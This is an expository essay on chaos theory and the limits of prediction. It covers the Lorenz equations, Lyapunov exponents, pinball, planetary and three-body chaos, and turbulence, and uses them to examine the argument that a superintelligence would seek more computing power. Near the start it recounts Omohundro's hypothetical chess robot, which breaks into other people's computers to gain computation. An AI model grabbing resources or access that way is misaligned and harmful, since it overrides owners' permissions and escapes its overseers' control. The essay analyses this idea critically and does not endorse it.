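# Chaos, Limits to Prediction and the Value of Computing Power to a Superintelligence

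## Chaos, prediction and the case for more computing power

Chaos theory is the branch of mathematics and physics that studies systems that follow exact laws but cannot be predicted far ahead. The weather is the standard example. The theory matters to the study of advanced artificial intelligence because one of that field's best-known arguments relies on prediction. The argument is that computation helps an agent predict the results of its actions, which is useful for almost any goal, so almost any sufficiently capable agent would have a reason to acquire more computing power.

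The argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend, among other things, to acquire resources and use them efficiently, unless something explicitly counteracts these tendencies. His favourite illustration is a chess robot, which he describes in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013). The robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It would win more often if it had more computation to search for moves, so breaking into other people's computers would help it pursue a goal that looked harmless.

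Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general idea "instrumental convergence". His thesis is that a few means raise the chances of achieving a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He counts cognitive enhancement and the acquisition of resources among these means, and takes intelligence to be, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A superintelligence would far exceed humans in nearly all cognitive tasks but still obey physical law. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would have reason to harvest resources elsewhere and build computers from them, to calculate better ways of using what it had at home.

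Bostrom qualifies this. In formal models, the value of a piece of information is how much better an agent can expect to do by deciding with it than without it, so information that will never change a decision is worth nothing. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Other philosophers, such as Thorstad in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenge the appeal to instrumental convergence itself. The objection from chaos is narrower, because a person who raises it can accept that foresight is useful to nearly everyone and doubt only the first step, that more computation brings more foresight.

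### From Laplace to Lorenz

That first step owes much of its appeal to an idea that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described in 1814, in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023). Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the situation of every being at one instant, and could analyse all these data. To such a mind "nothing would be uncertain", and the future would be as plain as the past. Later writers call it Laplace's demon.

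Laplace's demon has exact laws, an exact record of the present and unlimited powers of calculation. Computing power supplies only the last of these. Lacking the other two seems harmless when small errors in the inputs cause only small errors in the answers, as in astronomy, the science Laplace described as a faint image of his demon. An astronomer who gets a planet's position slightly wrong tonight will predict next year's position with only a slight error.

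Around 1960 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accidentally found a case where this fails. Some forecasters of the time believed that linear statistical methods could predict the weather as well as any numerical solution of the physical equations. Lorenz doubted that claim, and to test it he needed a simulated atmosphere whose weather never repeated, since repeating weather is trivial to forecast statistically. After many attempts he found a suitable set of twelve equations, which he ran on a small office computer.

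Lorenz (1993) recounts in *The Essence of Chaos* that he wanted to look at part of a run more closely, so he stopped the computer, typed in a line of numbers it had printed earlier and started it again. An hour later it had simulated about two months of weather, and the new numbers looked nothing like the old ones. He suspected a faulty vacuum tube, but when he checked, he found that the new run had initially matched the old one, then differed in the last decimal place, then in the place before that. The difference roughly doubled every four simulated days until the two runs no longer resembled each other, sometime in the second month.

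The machine was sound. It calculated with six decimal places but printed three, and Lorenz had typed in the printed figures. The American Physical Society gives one of the numbers as .506127 in memory against .506 on paper. The size of the slip fits the time it took to do its damage. Ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand, so an error of one part in a thousand grows as large as the quantity itself in ten doublings, or forty days. (The date is a little uncertain. Emanuel (2011), in *Edward Norton Lorenz*, puts the episode in 1961, but Lorenz remembered describing it at a meeting in Tokyo in 1960, which would make it earlier.)

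Lorenz then looked for the smallest system that would behave in the same way, and Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, presented it. It has three variables and describes, crudely, a layer of fluid that turns over as it warms from below:

dX/dt = 10(Y − X)
dY/dt = 28X − Y − XZ
dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

Here X measures how fast the fluid turns over, Y the temperature difference between its rising and sinking parts, and Z how far the temperature departs from a steady change with height. The equations contain no randomness, yet the fluid circulates one way for a while and then the other, and the number of swings between reversals follows no regular pattern.

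The same paper gives a general argument linking this irregularity to the failed forecast. A system with a finite number of variables, each staying within fixed limits, must eventually come back very close to a state it has been in before, because the range of possible states is limited. If states that start close together stay close together, then what follows the second visit must nearly match what followed the first, and the system must go on nearly repeating itself. So a system of this kind that never settles into repetition cannot keep neighbouring states together. Lorenz concluded that this makes it impossible to predict the atmosphere's sufficiently distant future by any method, unless the forecaster knows the present exactly. The argument does not establish how fast neighbouring states separate, and Lorenz wrote that, as far as the argument went, the limit for the real atmosphere might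 be a few days or a few centuries.

### What chaos is, and what it is not

Lorenz had run into sensitive dependence, in which nearly identical starting states move apart exponentially fast, on average, while they are still close. Its popular name, the butterfly effect, goes back at least in part to a 1972 talk in which Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He left the question open and pointed out that if a flap could cause a tornado, it could equally well prevent one.

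Chaos is bounded, deterministic behaviour that never settles into repetition and shows sensitive dependence. Exponential growth of errors is not enough to make a system chaotic. At compound interest, the gap between two slightly different deposits grows exponentially, but so do the deposits, so an estimate that is one per cent out at the start is still one per cent out after fifty years. In a bounded system, the error grows while the system stays within fixed limits, so the error eventually becomes as large as the system's own variation. Lorenz makes a related point about magnification. If a system turns a difference of one unit into a hundred, and a hundredth of a unit into one and never more, a careful enough measurement solves the problem permanently. In a chaotic system, a difference of a hundredth or even a millionth of a unit also grows to a hundred, but takes longer to do so.

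Lorenz gives the everyday example of an old-fashioned pinball machine. Each pin can magnify a small difference in the ball's direction about tenfold. An observer who judges the direction by eye, to the nearest degree or so, cannot predict the third or fourth pin the ball will strike. Electronic equipment that measured to a thousandth of a degree would extend the forecast by two or three pins.

The word "chaos" suggests several things that are not part of its definition, especially randomness. Lorenz calls a process random if more than one thing can happen next, and deterministic if only one can. The pinball's path is fixed once the ball leaves the plunger. It looks random only because two launches that seem identical to the player are slightly different. Real pinballs and real weather also contain a little true randomness, but Lorenz would still call them chaotic if a fairly realistic model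 still looked random with that randomness removed.

A simple system can be chaotic. Lorenz's paper showed this with three short equations at a time when, as Emanuel recounts, most physicists assumed that complex behaviour must come from a large number of interacting parts. Intricate structure can also arise without chaos. The Mandelbrot set, an ornate figure, comes from a rule that repeatedly moves a point around a plane. For most of the starting choices that belong to the set, the point soon settles into a periodic sequence with no sensitive dependence.

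The most important distinction for the argument about computing power is between chaos and sheer difficulty of calculation. Chess has no chaos of the relevant kind. The whole position is visible and the rules are complete, so there is nothing to measure, and only the amount of searching required limits how far ahead a player can see. Computational complexity theorists rate such problems by the number of elementary operations and the amount of memory they require, and *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) adds physical resources such as energy and free energy. An agent with enough resources can meet all of these requirements. Omohundro's chess robot is therefore about the most favourable example he could have picked, since calculation is the only difficulty in chess.

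### The doubling map

The opposite extreme is a system that needs almost no calculation, so that prediction is limited only by how precisely the starting point is known. The doubling map is one such system. It takes a number x between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops any whole-number part, and repeats this with the result. The rule is written x → 2x modulo 1.

One copy starts at 0.300 and another at 0.301. After four steps they are at 0.800 and 0.816, and after six at 0.200 and 0.264. After eight steps the first is back at 0.800 and the second is at 0.056. The initial error of one thousandth has doubled eight times, to about a quarter, and on the eighth step the second copy wrapped round past 1 while the first did not.

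The reason is easy to see in binary, where the digits after the point stand for halves, quarters, eighths and so on. Doubling a number moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the digit that has just crossed the point. So 0.10110… becomes 0.0110…, then 0.110…. A forecaster who measures the first ten digits of the starting point knows nine digits of the state after one step, five after five steps and none after ten. From then on, x depends on digits that nobody measured. These may look like random coin tosses, though they were all fixed at the start.

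More computing power does not extend the forecast here. The state after k steps is the fractional part of 2ᵏ times the starting value, which anyone can work out by hand. A machine a million times faster, given the same ten digits of the starting value, cannot find the eleventh. Finding it requires a better instrument, and each new digit the instrument reads extends the forecast by one step. This is the simplest case of a general formula relating the precision of a measurement to the length of the forecast.

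The doubling map is relevant to fluids and weather because it closely resembles a pattern Lorenz found in his three equations. He plotted each peak of the variable Z against the next one. The points fell on a thin curve, so each peak almost determined the next, and the curve appeared to be steeper than one-to-one everywhere. He idealised it as a rule on the numbers between 0 and 1 that doubles a number below a half and, for a number above a half, doubles its distance from 1. Under that rule too, a small initial error ε becomes 2ᵏε after k steps. Some starting points lead to repeating sequences (in the doubling map, 1/3 goes to 2/3 and back again), but the slightest error throws the sequence off the cycle, and nearly all starting points lead to sequences that never repeat.

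### Skill, horizons and errors

A forecast can be better than nothing long after it has stopped being accurate, so forecasters measure its skill, which is its improvement over a simple reference. One common score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's mean squared error to that of the reference. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that is no better than the reference scores 0. For weather, the usual reference is the normal conditions for that place and time of year, taken from the climate record. Heninger and Johnson make this comparison when they observe that simulations of the atmosphere, run far enough ahead, do worse than a guess from historical data.

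The predictability horizon is the lead time after which a forecast of the particular state is no better than a guess from long-run statistics. In the doubling map, x typically spreads its time evenly over the range from 0 to 1 in a long run. A forecaster who knows ten digits of the starting value can say no more than that from the tenth step on. The horizon limits only forecasts of the particular state, so the statement about long-run statistics stays true at any lead time.

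Two kinds of error shorten the prediction horizon. Initial-condition error is the difference between the true starting state and the forecaster's measurement or estimate of it. Model error comes from wrong or simplified equations, coarse resolution, or rounding during the calculation. Lorenz's accident involved only the first kind, because both runs used the same equations on the same machine. As an example of the second, suppose a forecaster knows x perfectly but multiplies by 2.001 at each step instead of 2. The first step puts the forecast off by up to a thousandth. Every later step doubles the existing error and adds a new one, so a small error in the equations grows in much the same way as a small error in the starting measurement.

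More computing power can reduce only some of the error in a forecast. Forecasters often use simplified equations or a coarse grid because they lack the computing power for anything better, and a bigger computer removes some of the resulting error. It can also produce a better estimate of present conditions from the same measurements, but it cannot supply missing measurements. Heninger and Johnson list further sources of uncertainty, including outside disturbances, heat and quantum effects, and argue that no amount of intelligence could remove some of these. They conclude that chaos limits what even a superintelligence could do.

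It is less obvious whether that conclusion should change anyone's view of what such a system would acquire. Omohundro's own account includes a "resource balance principle", under which a rational system divides its resources so that the last unit spent on each part of itself adds equally to expected utility. He applies this to sense organs as well as to computation. An agent that reached a predictability horizon might therefore acquire fewer processors and more sensors, or spend resources on controlling a system it could not predict. Bostrom argues that steeply declining returns need not end accumulation if acquiring more also takes fewer and fewer resources. An agent that wanted only to make 32 paperclips could keep using extra resources to check that it had made 32, as long as it had no better use for them. The two questions are therefore whether the predictability horizon limits what computation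 can achieve and, if it does, whether a capable agent would acquire anything different.

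## How exponential error growth limits a forecast

Every chaotic system offers a trade of precision for time like the doubling map's one step per binary digit, and its largest Lyapunov exponent sets the rate of exchange. This exponent, written L here, is the average exponential rate at which a very small error grows. Two states that start a small distance δ₀ apart will, after a time t, be about this far apart:

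δ(t) = δ₀ e^(Lt)

In the doubling map an error doubles at every step, so L is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.

### The horizon formula

Suppose a forecaster can put up with an error of size Δ. The forecast fails at the time T when the growing error reaches Δ, that is, when δ₀ e^(LT) = Δ. Dividing by δ₀ and taking logarithms gives

T = (1/L) ln(Δ/δ₀)

If Δ is about as large as the system's range of variation, T is the predictability horizon. Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani point out in *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* that T depends mainly on L, because it depends on the two errors only logarithmically.

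An instrument that cuts the starting error tenfold changes ln(Δ/δ₀) to ln(10Δ/δ₀), which adds ln 10, or about 2.3. This extends the forecast horizon by 2.3/L, or 3.3 error doubling times, whatever the original precision. Going from centimetres to millimetres therefore adds as much time as going from a nanometre to a tenth of a nanometre, although the second improvement is far harder to make. In Lorenz's twelve-equation weather model, where errors doubled every four days, each extra decimal digit of precision added about thirteen days.

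*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) applies this to superintelligence. Its example repeatedly squares a number and subtracts 1.9. The forecast lasts 49 steps if the starting value is wrong by 10⁻¹⁰, and 74 steps if that error is a million times smaller. The paper concludes that machines with vastly more computing power may predict the future only marginally better than people do.

The numbers fit the formula, with each extra digit of precision adding about four steps to the forecast. The paper's description of the gain as "1.5 times further" is less informative, because the ratio depends on the original horizon. The same 25 extra steps would make a five-step horizon six times as long. The experiment also varies only the precision of the measurement, so it provides evidence about better instruments but little about faster computers.

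### Pinball, planets and black holes

Simple geometry puts numbers on pinball, Lorenz's everyday example. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, imagines a ball bouncing without friction among three round discs, each with a radius R of 2 cm and separated from the others by a gap D of 5 cm. Suppose the ball's path passes a distance b to one side of a disc's centre. It strikes the disc at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. A small error db in the path shifts that angle by db/(R cos θ). The ball leaves the surface at the same angle as it arrived, so its outgoing direction is wrong by twice as much. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disc, the error has grown to at least

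(2D/R) × db = 5 db

The error therefore grows about fivefold per bounce, so L is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. Reducing the initial error tenfold extends the forecast by ln 10/ln 5, or about 1.4 bounces. An initial error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after twelve bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so the forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it.

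A camera that locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre makes it possible to predict about three bounces. A camera a million times more precise, accurate to the width of an atom, would add fewer than nine more. These figures overstate how far ahead the path can be predicted, because they assume the error grows only fivefold at each bounce, the minimum (glancing hits magnify it more), and because Heninger leaves out errors in the ball's velocity. More computing power would hardly help, because the path is simple enough to draw with a straightedge and compass. How far this limit restricts a player's skill is a separate question.

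The same formula applies to the planets, but their errors grow much more slowly. *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) describes how Laskar found chaos in the inner solar system in 1989. Calculating the orbits directly over long periods was then too slow, so he averaged out the planets' motion around their orbits and followed only the gradual change in the orbits themselves. The averaged equations had more than 150,000 terms, but a computer could solve them in steps of 500 years and cover 200 million years in a few hours. Laskar found a Lyapunov time, which is 1/L, of about five million years, so errors grow roughly tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to 150 metres after ten million years and to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after a hundred million.

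Pinball becomes unpredictable within seconds and the planets only after a hundred million years, but both forecasts last roughly twenty Lyapunov times. An error the width of an atom must grow by a factor of about e¹⁹ to reach the size of a pinball disc, and a 15-metre error in a planet's position must grow by about e²³ to reach the distance to the Sun. Because the length of a forecast depends only on the logarithm of the initial precision, the system's rate of error growth mostly determines how far ahead anyone can predict. Laplace could take astronomy as a model of perfect prediction because all of recorded history is a tiny fraction of one Lyapunov time for the planets.

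Three bodies that attract one another with comparable force can be much less predictable than the planets. *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length* (Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen, 2020) reports a test of this with 1,212 simulated systems of three equal masses, all starting at rest. Newton's laws work equally well backwards, so a sufficiently accurate simulation should return to its starting point when reversed. The researchers ran each simulation until one body escaped, then reversed it and checked whether all three bodies returned to their starting positions.

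At roughly the accuracy of ordinary computer arithmetic, about half the systems failed to return. Each further decimal digit of accuracy prevents only about one in fifteen of the remaining failures, according to the curve that Boekholt and colleagues fitted to their results.

They then applied the curve to three black holes, each with the mass of a million suns, about a parsec (3.3 light years) apart. The Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, is the scale at which physicists expect their present theories of space to break down, and a parsec is about 10⁵¹ times as long. In up to 5% of such triples, an error smaller than the Planck length would grow until it changed the outcome. The researchers call these systems fundamentally unpredictable.

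Those black holes started at rest, so they had no angular momentum. In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II*, Boekholt and Portegies Zwart (2023) found that systems with more angular momentum were more chaotic, contrary to their expectation. The unpredictable share rose to about 30%, partly because such systems stay together longer, which gives errors more time to grow. For three grains of dust, the share was close to 50%.

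These percentages depend on Newtonian simulations and on an assumption about how nature behaves at the Planck length, where nobody has observed it. Many starting states of three bodies also remain predictable. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) reports patches of starting states that lead to regular motion among the chaotic ones, at every magnification tried, including below the Planck length. Inside such a patch, a tiny displacement does not change the outcome.

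### The part of the error that computing can remove

To see how much time added computing power can buy, split the starting error δ₀ into two parts. Let m be the error that would remain if the forecaster extracted everything the measurements reveal about the present state. Let c be the extra error that comes from imperfect calculation, including a hasty estimate of that state. Some of c enters after the forecast has begun, but it grows in much the same way, so a simple budget can treat the two alike:

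T = (1/L) ln(Δ/(m + c))

Unlimited computing would reduce c to zero and leave m as it was. The horizon would move back by

(1/L) ln(1 + c/m)

If the two parts are equal, this is ln 2/L, the time the error takes to double. That is about three and a half million years for the inner planets and less than half a bounce for Heninger's pinball. If the two errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the gain is about half as large.

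Better computing extends a forecast much more when computing error is much larger than measurement error. If c is 999 times m, removing it adds about ten doubling times. While c is much larger than m, each halving of c adds nearly a full doubling time, but once c has fallen to the size of m, removing the rest adds only one more. Better instruments are limited in the same way. When the two errors are equal, a perfect measurement with an unchanged computer would also add one doubling time. An agent therefore has to improve both to keep extending its forecast.

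Kehlet and Logg (2013), in *Quantifying the computability of the Lorenz system*, measured such a budget for Lorenz's three equations. They found that the error at time T is roughly

(starting-data error + time-step error + rounding error) × 10^(0.388T)

with a constant in front of each error. A better computer can shrink the second and third errors, but all three grow at the same rate, about one decimal digit every 2.6 of the equations' time units. If the starting values are off by a millionth, the error reaches 1 after about 16 time units on any computer.

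If the starting values are exact, only errors in the calculation limit the forecast, and that limit is easy to extend. Kehlet and Logg estimate that each digit of arithmetic precision adds about 2.5 time units, so the sixteen digits of ordinary double-precision arithmetic are enough for about 40. They computed an accurate solution up to time 1,000 by carrying 420 digits, although the equations magnify any error by a factor of about 10³⁸⁸ over that time. Shortening the time steps alone would have failed, because taking more steps accumulates more rounding error.

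Arithmetic precision takes relatively little computation because the number of digits needs to grow only in proportion to the lead time. *On the reliability of computed chaotic solutions of nonlinear differential equations* (2009) reached 1,200 time units with 800 digits. It noted that processor time was growing faster than the length of the solution, and took this as a sign that chaos is "unpredictable in essence". *On the mathematically reliable long-term simulation of chaos of Lorenz equation* (2013) reported a reliable solution to 10,000 time units, using 4,180 digits and 1,200 processors of a Chinese supercomputer. A longer run needs more steps, and each step takes longer because the numbers have more digits. Together, these make computing time grow as a power of the lead time, which is far slower than exponential growth.

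Adding digits to a measurement is harder than adding them to a computation. To double the lead time, a programmer doubles the number of digits the computer carries, but an experimenter who measures to one part in a million has to reach one part in a trillion. The solution to time 10,000 starts from exact numbers that the researchers chose, whereas forecasting a real system that far ahead would require measuring its starting state to about one part in 10³⁸⁸⁰. For an apparatus a metre across, measuring to the Planck length would give about 35 digits, enough to forecast about 90 time units.

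### Knowledge of the start, in bits

Information theory offers another way to describe the same loss. Cecconi and colleagues imagine someone who wants to transmit the path of a chaotic system with one variable, to within an error Δ. The sender transmits the system's rule and its starting value, with an error of δ₀, and the receiver calculates the rest. Each time the receiver's error grows to Δ, the sender transmits a correction that reduces it to δ₀. A correction takes log₂(Δ/δ₀) bits, and the next is needed after an average time of (1/L) ln(Δ/δ₀). The corrections therefore take an average of L/ln 2 bits per unit of time, whatever the values of δ₀ and Δ.

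In the doubling map, the error grows at a rate of one bit per step, matching the one binary digit that the map drops at each step. In Lorenz's three equations, it grows at about 1.3 bits per time unit.

The general version of this rate is the Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy. To define it, suppose we divide the range of possible states into a finite number of cells and record at regular intervals which cell the system occupies. Each new entry gives an observer who has the whole record so far some average amount of new information. The Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy is the upper limit of that information per unit time over all ways of dividing the states into cells. A system that repeats itself has an entropy of zero, since the observer can soon predict every new entry. *Predictability in the large* describes the entropy as the bandwidth an observer needs to reproduce the system faithfully later.

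Most systems have several Lyapunov exponents, one for each independent direction in which two states can differ. Pesin's identity states that the Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy equals the sum of the positive ones:

h = L₁ + L₂ + … (positive exponents only)

Dividing h by ln 2 converts it to bits. The identity holds for a wide class of smooth systems, and in others the sum of the positive exponents is an upper bound on the entropy. The largest exponent usually determines when a forecast fails, while the sum determines how fast the forecaster loses information. If errors grow at the same rate in a million directions instead of one, the horizon for a given precision stays the same, but the observer needs a million times as much data to reach it.

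No program can avoid this loss. Cecconi and colleagues cite a theorem that, for almost every starting point, the length of the shortest program that reproduces a system's path grows by h/ln 2 bits per unit of time. The added bits amount to more digits of the starting state. The rate at which new measurements must supply these digits also matters for control.

### Uneven growth and large errors

The horizon formula uses an average growth rate, but errors grow unevenly. Kehlet and Logg found that errors in Lorenz's equations sometimes grow very fast and sometimes shrink. A standard estimate that assumes the fastest growth throughout would put the limit of sixteen-digit arithmetic at about 1.1 time units, but the actual limit is about 50. Kehlet and Logg's average rate gives limits of 40 time units for sixteen digits and 15 for six, whereas the growth along the actual path allows about 25 for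 six. A forecaster may therefore do much better or worse than the formula suggests, depending on the state of the system when the forecast begins.

Errors grow even more unevenly in three-body systems. They hardly grow while one body is on a long excursion away from the other two, but Boekholt and Portegies Zwart found sudden jumps in error when all three came close together.

The planets vary less, but their exponents do not settle on a single value even over the age of the solar system. *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System* (Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar, 2023) describes more than a thousand simulated futures of the inner planets with almost identical starting points. After five billion years, the average Lyapunov time in a run was most often about four million years, but in about 1% of runs it was ten million or more. *Lyapunov exponents in fundamental models of nonlinear resonance*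 (2024) reports that extensive simulations give a Lyapunov time of five to seven million years, and suggests that one much lower result may have come from runs too short to average out local variation.

The formula also holds only while errors are small. This limitation matters more, because ignoring it can make the horizon wrong by many orders of magnitude. Cecconi and colleagues give an example of a system with two parts. One part rotates steadily, like a planet in a regular orbit. The other is chaotic, and its errors double at each step on average. At every step the chaotic part pushes the rotating part slightly, with strength ε = 10⁻⁵.

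Together, the two parts form one chaotic system with an exponent of about ln 2. With a starting error of 10⁻¹⁰, the formula gives a horizon of about 33 steps. That is right for the chaotic part but far too short for the rotating part, because the error in the chaotic part stops growing once it is as large as that part's range. After that, the forecaster's ignorance of the chaotic part acts like a weak random push on the rotating part, whose error grows only as ε√t and takes about 1/ε² steps, or ten billion, to become large.

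An asteroid whose chaotic path slightly disturbs the planets is a real example. The asteroid soon becomes unpredictable, while the planets remain predictable for a very long time. To handle such cases, Cecconi and colleagues use a finite-size Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast errors of a particular size grow. It equals the ordinary exponent for very small errors but can be far lower for larger ones. When small errors grow faster than large ones, as in turbulence, each further digit of precision can also extend the forecast by less than the one before.

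### Heat, quantum uncertainty and outside disturbances

The formula puts no upper limit on the horizon, because δ₀ could in principle be arbitrarily small. But if physical noise keeps the effective starting error above some floor, the longest possible forecast is (1/L) ln(Δ/floor), and measuring more finely than that floor doesn't extend it.

Heninger sets the smallest possible error in a pinball's starting position at the width of an atom because, under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a more exact position makes the velocity less certain. But the quantum limit for an object as heavy as a pinball is much smaller. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculated the smallest uncertainty that quantum mechanics allows in the path of a billiard ball that travels a metre at one metre per second. It is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, two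 million times smaller than an atom. With that starting error, the prediction of Heninger's pinball would last about 21 bounces instead of 12.

Heat sets a higher minimum error. A steel pinball weighs about 80 grams, and at room temperature its random thermal motion has a typical speed of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second in any one direction. If the ball crosses the 5 cm gap at one metre per second, this motion moves it off course by about 10⁻¹¹ metres, a tenth of an atom's width, which limits the forecast to about 13 bounces. Heninger's figure is therefore about right for a machine at room temperature, but because of heat rather than the uncertainty principle. Cooling the machine or tracking the ball after launch would reduce the thermal error, but making it a million times smaller would still add fewer than nine bounces.

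A full quantum calculation would not make the forecast reliable. Heninger explains that the ball's wave function, which gives the probability of finding the ball in each place, spreads as fast as the classical error. Eventually the wave function covers the whole table, and the calculation yields only probabilities for where the ball will be.

Quantum uncertainty becomes important much sooner for light objects. On a billiard table where a ball travels about a metre between collisions, each collision magnifies an error about seventyfold, and Albrecht and Phillips estimate that quantum uncertainty determines which ball is hit next after only eight collisions. For molecules of air or water, it takes less than one collision. They also trace the randomness of a coin toss to quantum uncertainty. The timing of human nerve signals varies by about a millisecond, enough to change a coin's rotation by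 half a turn, and they attribute this variation to the motion of molecules in and around the nerve cells. They present this explanation as a plausibility argument. The figure for molecules comes from a short calculation and is much firmer.

For planets and stars, outside disturbances limit a forecast long before quantum uncertainty does. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart note that the pull of other bodies in the universe usually disturbs a three-body system by more than a Planck length. For the solar system, *Applying Astronomical Solutions and Milanković Forcing in the Earth Sciences* (2024) puts the limit for a fully calibrated astronomical timescale at about 50 million years into the past, and reports that changing the number of asteroids in a simulation eventually makes the calculated orbits diverge. *Passing Stars as an Important Driver of Paleoclimate* (2024) finds that the pull of passing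 stars shortens the period over which simulations can confidently reconstruct the Earth's orbit by about 10%. Astronomers can reduce the unaccounted-for disturbance by finding and tracking more of these bodies, but each tenfold reduction extends the predictable period by only about ten million years.

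## Why turbulence may have a limit no measurement can move

In the systems described so far, each extra decimal digit of precision extends the forecast by about the same amount of time, so only physical noise limits the horizon. In a turbulent fluid, each extra digit may add so much less time than the last that all of them together add only a finite amount. A forecaster could then improve the instruments forever without getting past a certain lead time. *Chaotic Hamiltonian dynamics of surface air temperature* (2018) calls predictability "smooth" if smaller errors extend the horizon indefinitely and "rough" if they do not.

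Lorenz proposed the rough case in 1969, in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*. He argued that two states of such a flow that differ by a small observational error will come to differ as much as two randomly chosen states, within a finite time "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". In *Beyond chaos* (2025), Eyink and Goldenfeld complain that physicists and mathematicians have widely misread this argument as an application of his 1963 work on chaos. The three equations in that work cannot produce the effect because they do not describe how small motions in a fluid disturb larger ones.

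### Adding up the eddies

A turbulent flow contains eddies of many sizes. Energy enters at the largest, passes down to smaller and smaller ones, and turns into heat where the eddies are small enough for viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, to stop them. In 1941 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov argued that between these extremes an eddy's typical speed u can depend only on its size ℓ and on ε, the energy that each kilogram of fluid passes down per second. Only one combination of ℓ and ε has the units of a speed:

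u = (εℓ)^(1/3)

The turnover time τ, in which an eddy carries fluid across its own width, is therefore

τ = ℓ/u = ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3)

Small eddies turn over faster than large ones. *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues, 2024) takes the largest eddies in the turbulent air near the ground to be a kilometre across and ε to be 0.04 in metric units. Those eddies move at 3.4 metres per second and turn over in about 290 seconds. An eddy an eighth as large takes a quarter as long, and a one-metre eddy takes three seconds.

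Now suppose a forecaster knows the whole flow except its smallest eddies. The unknown eddies push on those twice their size, and after about one turnover time the forecaster has lost track of the larger ones too. These then spoil the forecast of eddies twice as large again, and so on up. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, credit this form of the argument to the meteorologist Douglas Lilly. Each halving of size multiplies the turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63, so if τ₀ is the turnover time of the largest eddies, the error needs a total time of

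T = τ₀ (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …)

to work its way through all of them. This is a geometric series. Even with infinitely many terms it adds up to only 1/(1 − 0.63), or 2.7. The horizon for the kilometre-wide eddies is then about 13 minutes, however small the eddies in which the error started.

The early terms make up most of the sum. If eddies 125 metres across or smaller are unknown to the forecaster, the horizon is 11.1 minutes. If only those one metre across or smaller are unknown, it is 13.1 minutes. Gaining those two minutes requires measurements about 125 times closer together in each direction, or about two million times as many. Perfect knowledge of everything smaller than a metre would add another five seconds.

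The figure of 2.7 is a rough estimate, because the argument doesn't fix the time for each step at exactly one turnover. The important result is that the series converges, which it does as long as the steps get faster by a constant factor at each smaller scale.

The climate physicist Tim Palmer applies the same reasoning to computers. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air inside each box as uniform, so even with perfect observations it starts with an error at the scale of a box. In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, Palmer (2024) imagines a forecasting centre that keeps buying larger computers, each of which lets it halve the size of the boxes. If errors at the newly resolved scales grow twice as fast each time, the first purchase lengthens the forecast by a half of its original length, the second by a quarter and the third by an eighth, so even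 an infinite number of purchases would only double it.

The size of the velocity error, δ, gives another view of the limit. An error as large as the typical speed of some eddy grows at about the rate at which that eddy turns over, which Kolmogorov's formulas put at ε/δ². This is the finite-size Lyapunov exponent of turbulence. Multiplying it by δ gives the speed at which the error increases, ε/δ, and it follows that δ² grows steadily instead of exponentially. Apart from a constant factor, the time an error takes to grow from δ₀ to Δ is

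T = (Δ² − δ₀²)/ε

T is finite even if δ₀ is zero. A forecast that starts with an error one tenth of Δ lasts 99% as long as the longest possible forecast, and reducing that error another tenfold adds about 1%. Valadão and colleagues checked the growth law in simulations of a simplified turbulence model at two viscosities that differed a hundredfold. Errors grew at the same rate in both, in the range of eddy sizes where viscosity hardly matters.

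### Steeper spectra

The finite sum depends on how a flow shares its energy among eddies of different sizes. Physicists describe this with an energy spectrum, E(k), in which the wavenumber k is large for small eddies. Kolmogorov's argument gives a spectrum proportional to k^(−5/3). For a general spectrum k^(−n), Lorenz took the time an error needs to pass from one scale to the next to be proportional to

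k^((n−3)/2)

as *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024) explains. With n = 5/3 this is k^(−2/3), which is the 2/3 law again. With n = 3 the exponent is zero. Small eddies then have so little energy that they turn over no faster than large ones, and the series becomes 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which has no finite sum. Each halving of the smallest known eddy adds the same time as the last, exactly as in ordinary chaos. Between the two, the limit is finite but further off: for n = 2.5 the series adds up to 6.3 turnover times.

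This exposed a weakness in Lorenz's own calculation. He used equations for two-dimensional flow, which tend to produce a k^(−3) spectrum, but emphasised results for a k^(−5/3) spectrum that he had imposed. In 2008 Richard Rotunno and Chris Snyder extended his model to a related set of equations that do produce k^(−5/3). They found a finite prediction horizon for those equations and an unlimited one for two-dimensional flow with its k^(−3) spectrum. Lorenz's conclusion therefore holds only for flows with a shallow enough spectrum.

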